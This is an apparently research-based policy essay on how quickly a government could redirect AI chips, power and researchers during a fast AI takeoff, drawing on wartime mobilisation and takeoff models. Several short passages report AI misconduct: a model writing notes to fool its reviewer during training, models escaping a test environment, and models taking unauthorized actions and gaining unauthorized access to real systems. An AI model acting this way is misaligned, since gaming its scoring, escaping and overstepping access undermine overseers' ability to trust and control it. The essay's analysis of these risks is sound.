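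The government can use these powers to persuade a manufacturer to build a factory, but building it still takes time. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* reports that the department had not yet named any projects or funding when the government published the orders on April 23. In March the president had also given the department authority over the allocation of energy contracts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. The department could use that authority to move one data center to the front of the queue for a transformer, which would delay another project.

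U.S. states can also work against the federal government. *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers less than three months after the April orders. The moratorium does not apply to existing sites, so it would hinder building new computing capacity more than redirecting what already exists.

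But existing data centers could run short of electricity in a war. The regional grid Sofi examines serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, and it also powers half of America's aluminum capacity and 31 percent of its steel capacity. Developers plan data centers there that would draw 48.5 gigawatts, roughly 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. If arms production rose sharply, the government might have to choose between powering metal production and powering data centers. An order to free chips for government use would achieve little unless the government also secured electricity to run them.

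#### How wartime governments handled materials

Britain brought steel, timber and other important materials under government control almost as soon as it entered the war in September 1939. It could act quickly because officials had prepared the controls beforehand and chosen people from the industries to run them. The controls let the government decide who received the steel, but they did not increase the supply. A modern government could take control of chip and transformer deliveries just as fast, but that would not increase the supply either.

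Replacing a lost supply took much longer. American chemists had made good tires from synthetic rubber by 1934, but natural rubber was so cheap that companies had little reason to invest, and the prewar stockpile was small. After imports stopped, the government had to choose a type of synthetic rubber and deal with a patent dispute. A presidential committee chose one in September 1942, and Standard Oil had a plant making a main ingredient by May 1943. Rockoff shows that synthetic rubber did not make up for the lost imports until 1944, more than two years after Pearl Harbor.

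Some wartime construction was much faster. The government awarded contracts for the Big Inch, an oil pipeline from Texas toward the East Coast, in July 1942, and oil was flowing by February 1943. The Justice Department had settled a large antitrust case against the pipeline companies on easy terms so that they could build. A government facing a similar danger today could remove delays from permits and lawsuits too, which would make construction faster than Carnegie's peacetime estimates. But the Big Inch used a known technology and pipe that American mills could make, while faster permits would not supply a data center with chips that had to come from Taiwan.

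## Research staff and knowledge that is not written down

A government with machines, chips and legal orders would still need people who know how to use the equipment. In 1942, welders from car-body plants learned aircraft work in three to six weeks. The argument that redirection would be slower for AI depends on the premise that workers from other fields could not learn AI research this quickly, because few people know how to train the best models and they have never fully written down how they do it.

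### What bomb designers could not write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if every designer of atomic bombs retired without training a successor, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if they still had the documents.

They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store in a file and send to strangers. People usually learn tacit knowledge beside someone who already has it, as children learn to ride a bicycle, and some of it may be impossible to write down.

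The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The laboratories had very detailed computer programs for predicting explosions, but one interviewee said the programs accounted for at most 95 percent of the physics and sometimes only half. Designers used their judgment to decide which predictions to trust. They thought a newcomer took five years to become useful, and one put the number of good designers in the country at about 50 in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up.

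If so much of the skill is unwritten, copying a bomb should be hard even with good instructions. In 1945, Soviet physicists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos. Copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain began its own copy in 1947 with help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years.

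Tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium, and Britain had far less money than the United States. Some of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were defending nuclear tests and their own jobs, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgment. Other countries' first tests also seem to have all worked.

An exercise from the 1960s, described in Nautilus, is further evidence against a strong version of the claim. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. After about two and a half years, they had a design that experts judged credible, though they never had to build it. Their lack of tacit knowledge seems to have slowed them down by years without stopping them.

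Los Alamos could not hire experienced atomic bomb designers, because there were none. The first plan, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, including an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. A few people with rare skills made a large difference. For example, Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, helped the physicists understand implosion. Most of the others brought skills from neighboring fields and learned the rest on the job.

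### The equivalent skills in AI

Training an AI model should be easier to document than building a bomb, because much of the method is already computer code. But engineers also need to know what to do when a training run goes wrong, and they can't learn that from the code.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in RL training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff recognized this as a sign that the model was learning to fool the scoring system. They went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A less experienced team might have dismissed the notes as harmless and continued training.

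Meta published an unusually candid record of such decisions after training OPT-175B, a language model, on 992 GPUs in 2021 and 2022. Hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When training became unstable, engineers had to judge which earlier checkpoint was still healthy, restart from it and lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Their published logbook put some of this experience in writing for others to use.

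Choosing experiments takes judgment. A developer can afford only a few very large training runs, so its researchers test ideas on small models and guess which will still work on a large one, because some improvements disappear at scale. Companies seldom publish their failed experiments, so a new team may spend weeks on an idea that an experienced researcher would have quickly rejected.

Staff also need practical knowledge of how to run a large cluster. Faults in GPUs and their memory interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 almost four times a day, and engineers had to tell a bad chip from a software error while thousands of machines waited. Some of this knowledge applies only to one company's systems. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Several misconfigurations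 had caused the error, and the investigation found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. Outsiders who took over that code would not have known where to look for its faults.

AI engineers can often see the effect of a change within hours or days, whereas bomb designers could run only a few expensive nuclear tests. A good software engineer should therefore need much less than five years to become useful. Experience with the largest training runs takes longer to acquire, because even a leading company does few of them.

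### How few people have the skill, and how fast it spreads

Salaries suggest companies regard the best researchers as very scarce. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. But a company may pay that much partly to keep a researcher from its rivals, so the offer is a poor measure of how long a replacement would take to learn the job.

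Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies do not have much "secret sauce". Developers of open models are not far behind, even though they have less computing and worse data. In April 2026, Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the US Senate that Chinese companies catch up quickly for several reasons, including their own inventive scientists, theft by hackers and insiders, and distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model (Toner, 2026). Because all of these operate at once, we cannot tell from the speed of catching up how much knowledge travels with staff.

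Research staff can take unwritten knowledge with them when they move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that a confidentiality agreement can protect a particular secret but not a researcher's general skill. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026) counted 38 researchers who moved directly between leading developers from January 2025 to August 20, 2026, including 14 who went from OpenAI to Meta. The count is very rough because it comes from an automated scan of news reports, and other scans on the same site found between 21 and 31. It probably misses researchers who are not famous.

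Several competing companies can train leading models, so no single group is the only one with the general skill. A government with one willing developer could get most of what it needed. Expertise is scarcer for a particular system, where perhaps two or three people understand how an important part works.

### Contractors who had to teach their rivals

In the Second World War, the US government tried to spread know-how by telling companies to share it. Philip Reed told the War Production Board conference in February 1942 that any contractor's methods for making a military item were "100 percent available" to any other contractor. A new producer could send its staff to an experienced one to study the tools and take courses. If the experienced company resisted, the Board would intervene, and if its teachers were too busy, the Board would send the visitors elsewhere.

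This saved newcomers from working out every method for themselves, but it took time from people who were already producing. Some early contractors were "literally swamped" with training, Reed said, and asked whether the government wanted them to train other companies or make weapons.

An invented example shows how long such training can take to pay off. Suppose that 20 experts spend half their time for six months teaching 40 newcomers, who produce nothing until the course ends and then do half as much as an expert. The cost is

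20 × 0.5 × 6 = 60 expert-months.

Afterward the newcomers do the work of 20 experts, so they make up the loss in three more months, nine months after the government began. In a shorter emergency, the government would do better to leave the experts to their work.

Rival AI developers could share some knowledge much faster, because documents and code, once written, can be passed on without a teacher. They have already done this with security problems. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment in July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. By July 30, Anthropic had reported three. It then gave outside testers a list of precautions, including telling a model explicitly which systems it must not touch.

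AI developers would probably share defensive methods readily but hold back the research that makes their models better. A carmaker that taught a competitor to make machine guns lost little, because neither expected to sell them to consumers after the war. An AI developer that explained its training methods would be giving away the core of its business. A government could offer payment and protection from antitrust cases, but when the emergency ended, it could not make competitors forget what they had learned.

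### How long it takes to move people

How long it takes to redirect researchers depends heavily on whether they must change employers or move into secret work. The table combines recorded cases with rough estimates.

| Move | First useful output | Larger result | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task at the same company | Probably days to weeks | Most of Anthropic's reassigned teams met their goals in two to three months | Learning an unfamiliar part of the system |
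| New employer | About four months for xAI's first public model | A year or more to match the leaders | New code, machines and colleagues |
| Classified government work | Weeks with temporary access | About eight months for ordinary top secret clearance, before any work | Vetting and citizenship |

#### A new task at the same company

The best recent example of the first kind of move began in early April 2026, when Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training new models to working on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports. Each team had to meet strict goals before it could return to its old work, and most had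 done so by early summer.

The engineers stayed at the same company, kept their accounts and still worked with much of the code they knew. They also had clear tasks, such as blocking outgoing internet traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights. The two to three months are therefore strong evidence of how quickly a willing company can redirect engineers to a specific goal, but weaker evidence of how quickly a product engineer could move into open-ended research.

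Anthropic says it also overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies, where its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company reassigned 150 people quickly, but to work on dangers it had already identified.

#### A new employer

Hiring researchers away can take days, but a new team needs much longer to produce a good model. Elon Musk announced his company xAI in July 2023 with a small group of researchers, most of whom had worked at leading developers. It released its first Grok model to a limited group of users less than four months later. That was very fast, even counting from March, when the company was incorporated, though the model was well behind OpenAI's GPT-4.

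Microsoft took longer. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own models, and announced its first large in-house model 17 months later. Its contract with OpenAI had limited what it could build, so a lack of expertise probably explains only part of the delay.

A government could avoid much of this by leaving researchers with their employers and asking several companies to work on separate parts of a problem. It would lose the advantage of having the best people in one room, but the researchers could start the next day on machines they already know.

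#### Government and classified work

Researchers who move into secret government work usually need a security clearance. In late 2024, an ordinary top secret clearance took about eight months on average, less than half as long as Anthropic's clearance as a company. These times may be falling, since the US clearance agency said AI was speeding up its work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But an official also said the agency was "trying" to have AI make small decisions and then pass them to a human, so faster checks do not mean that applicants can start secret work the same day.

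An agency can grant temporary access before an investigation ends, or ignore the usual standards if it wants somebody badly enough. J. Robert Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months when General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, ordered his clearance in July 1943 despite security officers' objections to his communist associates.

Citizenship is a harder obstacle. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its citizens, though a foreigner with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access to less secret material. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, write that "a large fraction" of researchers at leading American developers are Chinese nationals, but give no number. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. That figure covers researchers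 worldwide and counts where they studied, so it does not measure the share of foreign nationals at American companies.

The US government has already shown that it can exclude foreign staff abruptly. On June 12, 2026, it required a license before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the government lifted the restriction on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. A similar order during an emergency could remove part of the research staff when the government most needed them.

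The security concern is real. During the Manhattan Project, a rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, a spy who came to Los Alamos with the British mission. It would also have kept out Taylor, who came with the same mission and helped explain how implosion worked.

An invented example shows how exclusions and refusals add up. Suppose that 40 percent of a research group are foreigners who cannot get access in time, and that a quarter of the others decline to join. Only 45 percent remain. If *k* people understand an important system and each is equally likely to come, the chance that none of them does is

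0.55^*k*.

This is about 30 percent for a system that two people understand and 5 percent for one that five understand. The real risk may be higher, because close colleagues often make such decisions together.

The government could reduce the loss by securing the developer's offices instead of moving its staff into a government laboratory. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies help willing companies vet their employees. If agencies did this before an emergency, the months of vetting would not delay the response.

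### Whether researchers would agree to the work

An AI company may have to obey a government order, but its researchers can resign. The president's power to set priorities under the Defense Production Act expressly excludes contracts of employment. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans forced labor except as punishment for a crime, though the courts have allowed military conscription.

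Governments had more control over workers in the 1940s. From 1941, Britain could forbid people in essential industries to leave their jobs without permission. The United States had a military draft, and the army sent more than a thousand soldiers with technical training to Los Alamos. Men in important war jobs could often avoid the draft, which gave them a strong reason to stay.

Even then, the army needed the leading scientists' consent. It first planned to make them officers, but several objected, and the laboratory opened under civilian rules. The physicist Robert Bacher wrote in his acceptance letter that if the laboratory became military, the letter would serve as his resignation from that day.

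Tacit knowledge makes compulsion even less useful, because a supervisor cannot easily tell whether a researcher failed to see a promising experiment or chose not to mention it. Factory work is easier to check, since a supervisor can count the rivets a worker has placed. A government could also make a developer keep its computers running much more easily than it could make researchers produce good ideas.

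Researchers can also act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. The board could not realistically replace nearly the entire staff, and a government that took over the company would have had the same problem.

Whether researchers cooperate depends largely on what the government wants them to do. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Employees who refuse one military task may still be willing to protect hospitals from hackers.

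The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. A government that wanted to slow risky research or make existing models safer could probably recruit from the signatories. If it asked them to build a more powerful model before China did, some might see that as the race they had asked it to prevent.

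Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so the signatures do not show how many signers would actually change jobs. Others in the same companies may instead be more willing to work on a national race than on a slowdown. A government that announced a purpose acceptable to both groups could start with more people, but it would risk losing some of them if the purpose later changed.

### AI agents as research staff

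One could argue that these difficulties all matter less now that developers depend less on people. An AI agent needs no visa, salary or notice period, and a government could copy it onto another machine and give it a new task with a written instruction. The model may refuse some requests, and the government would need to secure and monitor it, but these problems are different from recruiting thousands of specialists.

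Developers' own measures suggest that agents already do a great deal of the work. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May. In September, it reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

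OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. But people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In July, OpenAI had said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

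These are companies' reports about their own products, and outsiders cannot check most of them. They also measure different things. For example, a researcher might let an agent write nearly all the code for an experiment but still supply the idea that made the experiment worth running.

#### An independent test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take over that part of the work. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables had changed so much that a model might no longer be reliable.

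For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU time and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers for criticism. The papers were not public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The human authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing that was very hard to understand. The agents had produced only minor findings of interest.

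The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents failed mainly where the work called for judgment. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them too soon and fell back on weaker ones. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticized, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

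This looks very much like a lack of tacit knowledge. The agents could read the literature and follow explicit methods, but they did not know when a result was too weak to believe or when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all of the same failures.

However, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have since released stronger models. The researchers plan further tests and acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving a known score. Agents have done far better at improving a known score, as in the automated alignment study, where each failure already had a test.

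#### What agents would change in an emergency

This division of labor matters more to a government than the share of code that agents write. A few experienced people might direct a very large number of agents to search software for known kinds of flaw, but a government that wants a new approach to alignment still needs researchers who can recognize a promising result.

Suppose that agents take over 80 percent of a research project and do that part ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 20 percent at their old speed. If the two kinds of work cannot overlap, the project goes

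1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times as fast as before.

Now suppose that half the people leave and the others take twice as long to do the human part. The project then goes

1 / (0.4 + 0.8/10) ≈ 2.1 times as fast.

The project is still faster than it was without agents, but losing half its researchers has cut its speed by 42 percent. Doubling the number of agents would barely help, because the project now spends five-sixths of its time waiting for the remaining researchers.

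## Lead times set against the speed of an AI takeoff

Whether a state can redirect AI computing and researchers fast enough depends on how long the redirection takes and how much time the state has. A project that has lost half its researchers can still succeed if the danger it addresses is years away.

### A test for acting in time

A state acts in time if

recognition + decision + execution < window.

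The window runs from the first usable warning to the point where action no longer helps. Recognition is the time officials need to understand the warning, decision is the time they then take to issue an order or sign a contract, and execution is the lead time.

A government may face several deadlines in one takeoff, depending on its goals. If it wants AI agents to find flaws in its software, they need to do so before attackers can find and use the same flaws. If it wants to halt training, it has to act before a dangerous model escapes its developer's control or a rival copies it. Alignment research may have to be done before AI systems begin to build successors that people can't check. These deadlines are rarely sharp. For example, repairing a hospital's software after the first attacks still prevents later ones.

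Execution time depends on the critical path through computers, weights, law and staff. Suppose that a government wants newly recruited researchers to run a developer's model on a classified network. Using round figures from earlier cases, switching the computers takes a day, the developer takes three weeks to accept a legal order, the secure installation takes four months, and security clearances take eight. If all four can start at once,

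execution = max(1 day, 3 weeks, 4 months, 8 months) = 8 months.

The four times add up to almost 13 months and average about three, but neither figure is the wait before the researchers can start. If the clearances can begin only after the developer accepts the order, execution takes the sum of those two times, almost nine months. Giving the staff temporary access would cut that to about four months. If the government also left the work in the developer's building, with the developer's staff, it could start in about three weeks. Choosing a task that avoids the slow steps therefore saves the most time.

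Governments may be slow to recognize a takeoff because the best evidence is inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that developers use new AI systems internally first, and that current reporting rules either leave out this use or do not specify what to report. They want governments to know what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how companies divide their research spending. If developers reported these figures every three months, officials could not see a change until six weeks after it happened, on average, which is a quarter of the length of a six-month takeoff.

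Decisions can take even longer. The US government began rearming in mid-1940 but did not stop car production until January 1942, about a year and a half later. According to Astral Codex Ten, a takeoff lasting about a year would leave no time even for safety legislation, so the outcome would depend on a few people inside the companies. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

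### How fast a takeoff might be

Most estimates of takeoff speed concern a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms and training data while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. They use different start and end points, so they cannot simply be averaged.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modeled how fast AI would progress once it could do all the work of AI research. The result depends on how much this automation speeds up software progress at first, how strongly each improvement speeds up later research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They ran the model many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in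 that time.

The limit is the weakest part of the model, because its estimates are interviewees' guesses about how much efficiency could improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the modelers agreed with a critic that the limit was much more uncertain than the model assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic accelerations more likely.

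The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year, but its forecasters think it could be up to five times faster or slower, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, they listed ways smarter AI could save time without more computing power. They also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but the same computers, and most said somewhat faster. The one-year figure comes from compounding such gains, so it depends heavily on judgment.

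In a note added in November 2025, the forecasters clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were later. In *AI 2040*, members of the same group have superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do not intervene. A later date gives a state more time to prepare but does not slow the takeoff once it begins.

#### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself yet

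Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They trace a loop in which better models make research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms make better models. The acceleration sustains itself if

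return to research × productivity gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The points are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Their rough estimate is that it has raised productivity by only 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which gives

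1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

The loop is therefore too weak at present, though Cunningham and colleagues find that it is getting stronger. The result is also sensitive to the data. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure to ten would double the return to research and raise the result to about 1.2, above the threshold. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the loop is weaker.

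Two of the economists wrote in a note for the research organization METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They also describe several ways an acceleration might soon end. For example, if two processes each use half the computing in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, the run will still need half as much computing as before even if the improved process needs none. Officials could mistake such a short spurt for the start of a takeoff, which makes a real takeoff harder to recognize.

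#### What might happen after full automation

Chan and colleagues describe a later stage, when AI can do all AI research. They use a measure of the returns to research, *r*, that compares the growth in research labor with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

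These findings are consistent with the weak loop that Cunningham and colleagues found, because AI does only part of the research today. But the condition that nothing else slows progress is hard to meet. Research also needs computing power for experiments, data and perhaps some work that AI can't do, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress. Their group includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work well but have an interest in how powerful their products appear.

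Many models predict that AI capability will rise toward infinity by a fixed date, though nobody expects this literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such a rise is mathematically possible only if the time between one generation of AI and the next shrinks toward zero. If every generation takes at least three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date. A government could also lengthen the cycle by requiring a one-month safety review after each three-month generation, which would reduce the number of generations in a year from four to three.

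Other estimates are slower. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and found that growth becomes explosive within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* adds that if the feedback is only just strong enough, the effects may take many decades to show. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect change to take decades, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. Their argument is mainly about AI's effects on the economy, so it does not rule out a fast takeoff inside a few companies.

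*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over whether such an acceleration is possible and when it might come. A government should therefore test its plans against takeoffs of very different lengths.

### Three takeoffs and three lead times

The fast lead time here is the 37 days a British shoe factory took to start making milling cutters. The middle one is the 11 months Britain took to convert two-thirds of its car industry, and the slow one is the 18 months Microsoft took to put an OpenAI model on a classified network. These measure somewhat different things, since the shoe factory's figure is for a first batch and the car industry's is for a large share of its capacity.

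Suppose the warning comes on the first day of the takeoff, states take two months to recognize it and decide what to do, and action helps only during the first half of the takeoff. The table shows how early or late each response would be.

| Lead time | Six-month takeoff (3-month window) | Two-year takeoff (12-month window) | Ten-year takeoff (60-month window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | About a week late | Almost 9 months early | 4.7 years early |
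| 11 months | 10 months late | 1 month late | 3.9 years early |
| 18 months | 17 months late | 8 months late | 3.3 years early |

In a six-month takeoff, even the shoe factory would have been a week too slow. A government could make up that week by deciding faster, but the other two responses would still come too late, because their lead times alone are longer than the takeoff. The government would have to rely on work that developers could start almost at once, such as running existing models on their own machines.

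The result for a two-year takeoff depends heavily on when the window for action closes. If action helped until the last day of the takeoff, all three responses would arrive in time, the slowest with four months to spare. For the one-year takeoff that *AI 2027* treats as most likely, the window would be six months under the original assumptions, and only the 37-day response would arrive in time.

In a ten-year takeoff, a state could do much more than redirect existing computing and researchers. It would have time to build data centers, train new staff and try again if its first plan failed. The wartime record would then be more encouraging, because governments that began badly in 1940 had become very productive by 1943.

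Two months for recognition and decision is probably optimistic. If recognition and decision took 18 months, as the decision to stop making cars did, the 37-day response would arrive more than seven months late in the two-year case. Reducing execution from 11 months to 37 days saves less than ten months, so a government that took 18 months to decide would lose more time than fast execution could save.

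A first useful output may also be too small to matter. The shoe factory needed several more weeks to reach 3,000 cutters a week. If the government needs 30,000 accelerators to search for flaws but has only 300 running on the first day, the time to full output is the better figure to compare with the window.

### Progress missed during the delay

Delay can also be stated as the AI progress that happens in the meantime. One common measure, developed by METR, is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted as the time the task would take a skilled person. If this length doubles at a steady rate,

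doublings missed = lead time / doubling time.

It is reasonable to assume that the length of the research tasks AI can do doubles every four months. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems could do only seconds-long research tasks in 2023 and can now do tasks that take experts hours to days. Going from 30 seconds to 16 hours, for example, takes about 11 doublings. If that took three and a half years, each doubling took a little under four months.

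Steady doubling is not a takeoff, however, because progress speeds up in a takeoff. The last column of the table below therefore uses the faster path that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation. A simple curve that fits their figure of a tenfold pace after 18 months is

pace after *t* months = 1 / (1 − *t*/20),

where 1 is today's pace. Adding up the progress along this curve gives −20 ln(1 − *t*/20) months of progress at today's pace, and dividing by four gives the doublings.

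| Lead time | Doublings missed at a steady pace | Length of task AI can do, if it starts at 16 hours | Doublings missed after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 0.3 | About 20 hours | 0.3 |
| 11 months | 2.75 | About 108 hours, or almost three working weeks | 4 |
| 18 months | 4.5 | About 360 hours, or nine working weeks | 11.5 |

If AI progress stays steady, a plan made for today's models would need little change after 37 days. After 18 months, models could do tasks more than 20 times as long, and the plan might protect against the wrong dangers. Acceleration would make an 18-month response much worse but barely affect a 37-day one, because most of the extra progress would come late. Saving a month therefore helps a government more if its plan is slow to begin with.

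These numbers are only a rough stand-in for the speed of a takeoff. The fitted curve rises to infinity after 20 months, which cannot happen. Ord's argument about the time between generations makes such a rise less plausible even as an approximation. After 11.5 doublings, AI could complete tasks that would take a person about 23 working years, but nobody has a set of such tasks to test AI on, so the figure has little practical meaning.

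Task length also leaves out much of what a government cares about. A model can complete long programming tasks without being able to run a laboratory or persuade a general. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Task length could also understate the importance of an improvement, because a small gain in finding software flaws might matter more than several doublings elsewhere. Part of the steady trend comes from additional chips, so the doubling time might not hold if the supply of chips stopped growing.

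### Warning that comes years early

Warning may come long before the emergency, which would make lead times less of a worry. The United States began rearming about a year and a half before Pearl Harbor, and its preparations in that time are partly why the car industry could convert so quickly in 1942.

Some warning about AI has arguably already arrived. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. A classified installation that began in late 2026 and took as long as Microsoft's would also finish around mid-2028. If a government had done eight months of work on an 11-month plan before the decision, only three months would remain, and the plan could work in a two-year takeoff under the assumptions above.

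But early warning helps only if governments and companies act on it. American carmakers knew about the war in Europe in 1940 and still increased their civilian sales, because nobody made them stop. The evidence was also clearer then. Germany had plainly defeated France, while economists studying AI still disagree about whether a self-sustaining acceleration will happen. A government that waits for proof might not act until the takeoff is well under way.

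A state can prepare without being certain, though. It can agree on prices, clear staff, install secure machines and write the legal orders without redirecting any work. The research organization GovAI, which published a summary of the work by Chan and colleagues, suggests building the option to shut down high-stakes AI experiments. Creating that option costs much less than using it, so an early, uncertain warning is a better reason to prepare than to redirect work immediately.

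### AI that speeds up government

The comparison so far assumes that governments work at their usual speed while AI research gets faster. But AI might also help officials draft contracts, check software for security problems and compare plans. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about factories, using the history of Willow Run. *AI 2027* assumes that if people in the 1940s could convert industry in three years, superintelligence could do it in one, though the Astral Codex Ten writer admits to being skeptical.

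For redirection, the gain depends on how much of the delay is paperwork. Suppose that an 11-month plan consists of seven months of contracts, security reviews and software work, followed by four months of physical work and legal waiting periods. If AI does the first part ten times as fast,

new lead time = 7/10 + 4 = 4.7 months.

That is less than half the original time, so in the two-year case the response would come early instead of late. It would still be too slow for a six-month takeoff. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because it would not shorten the remaining four months.

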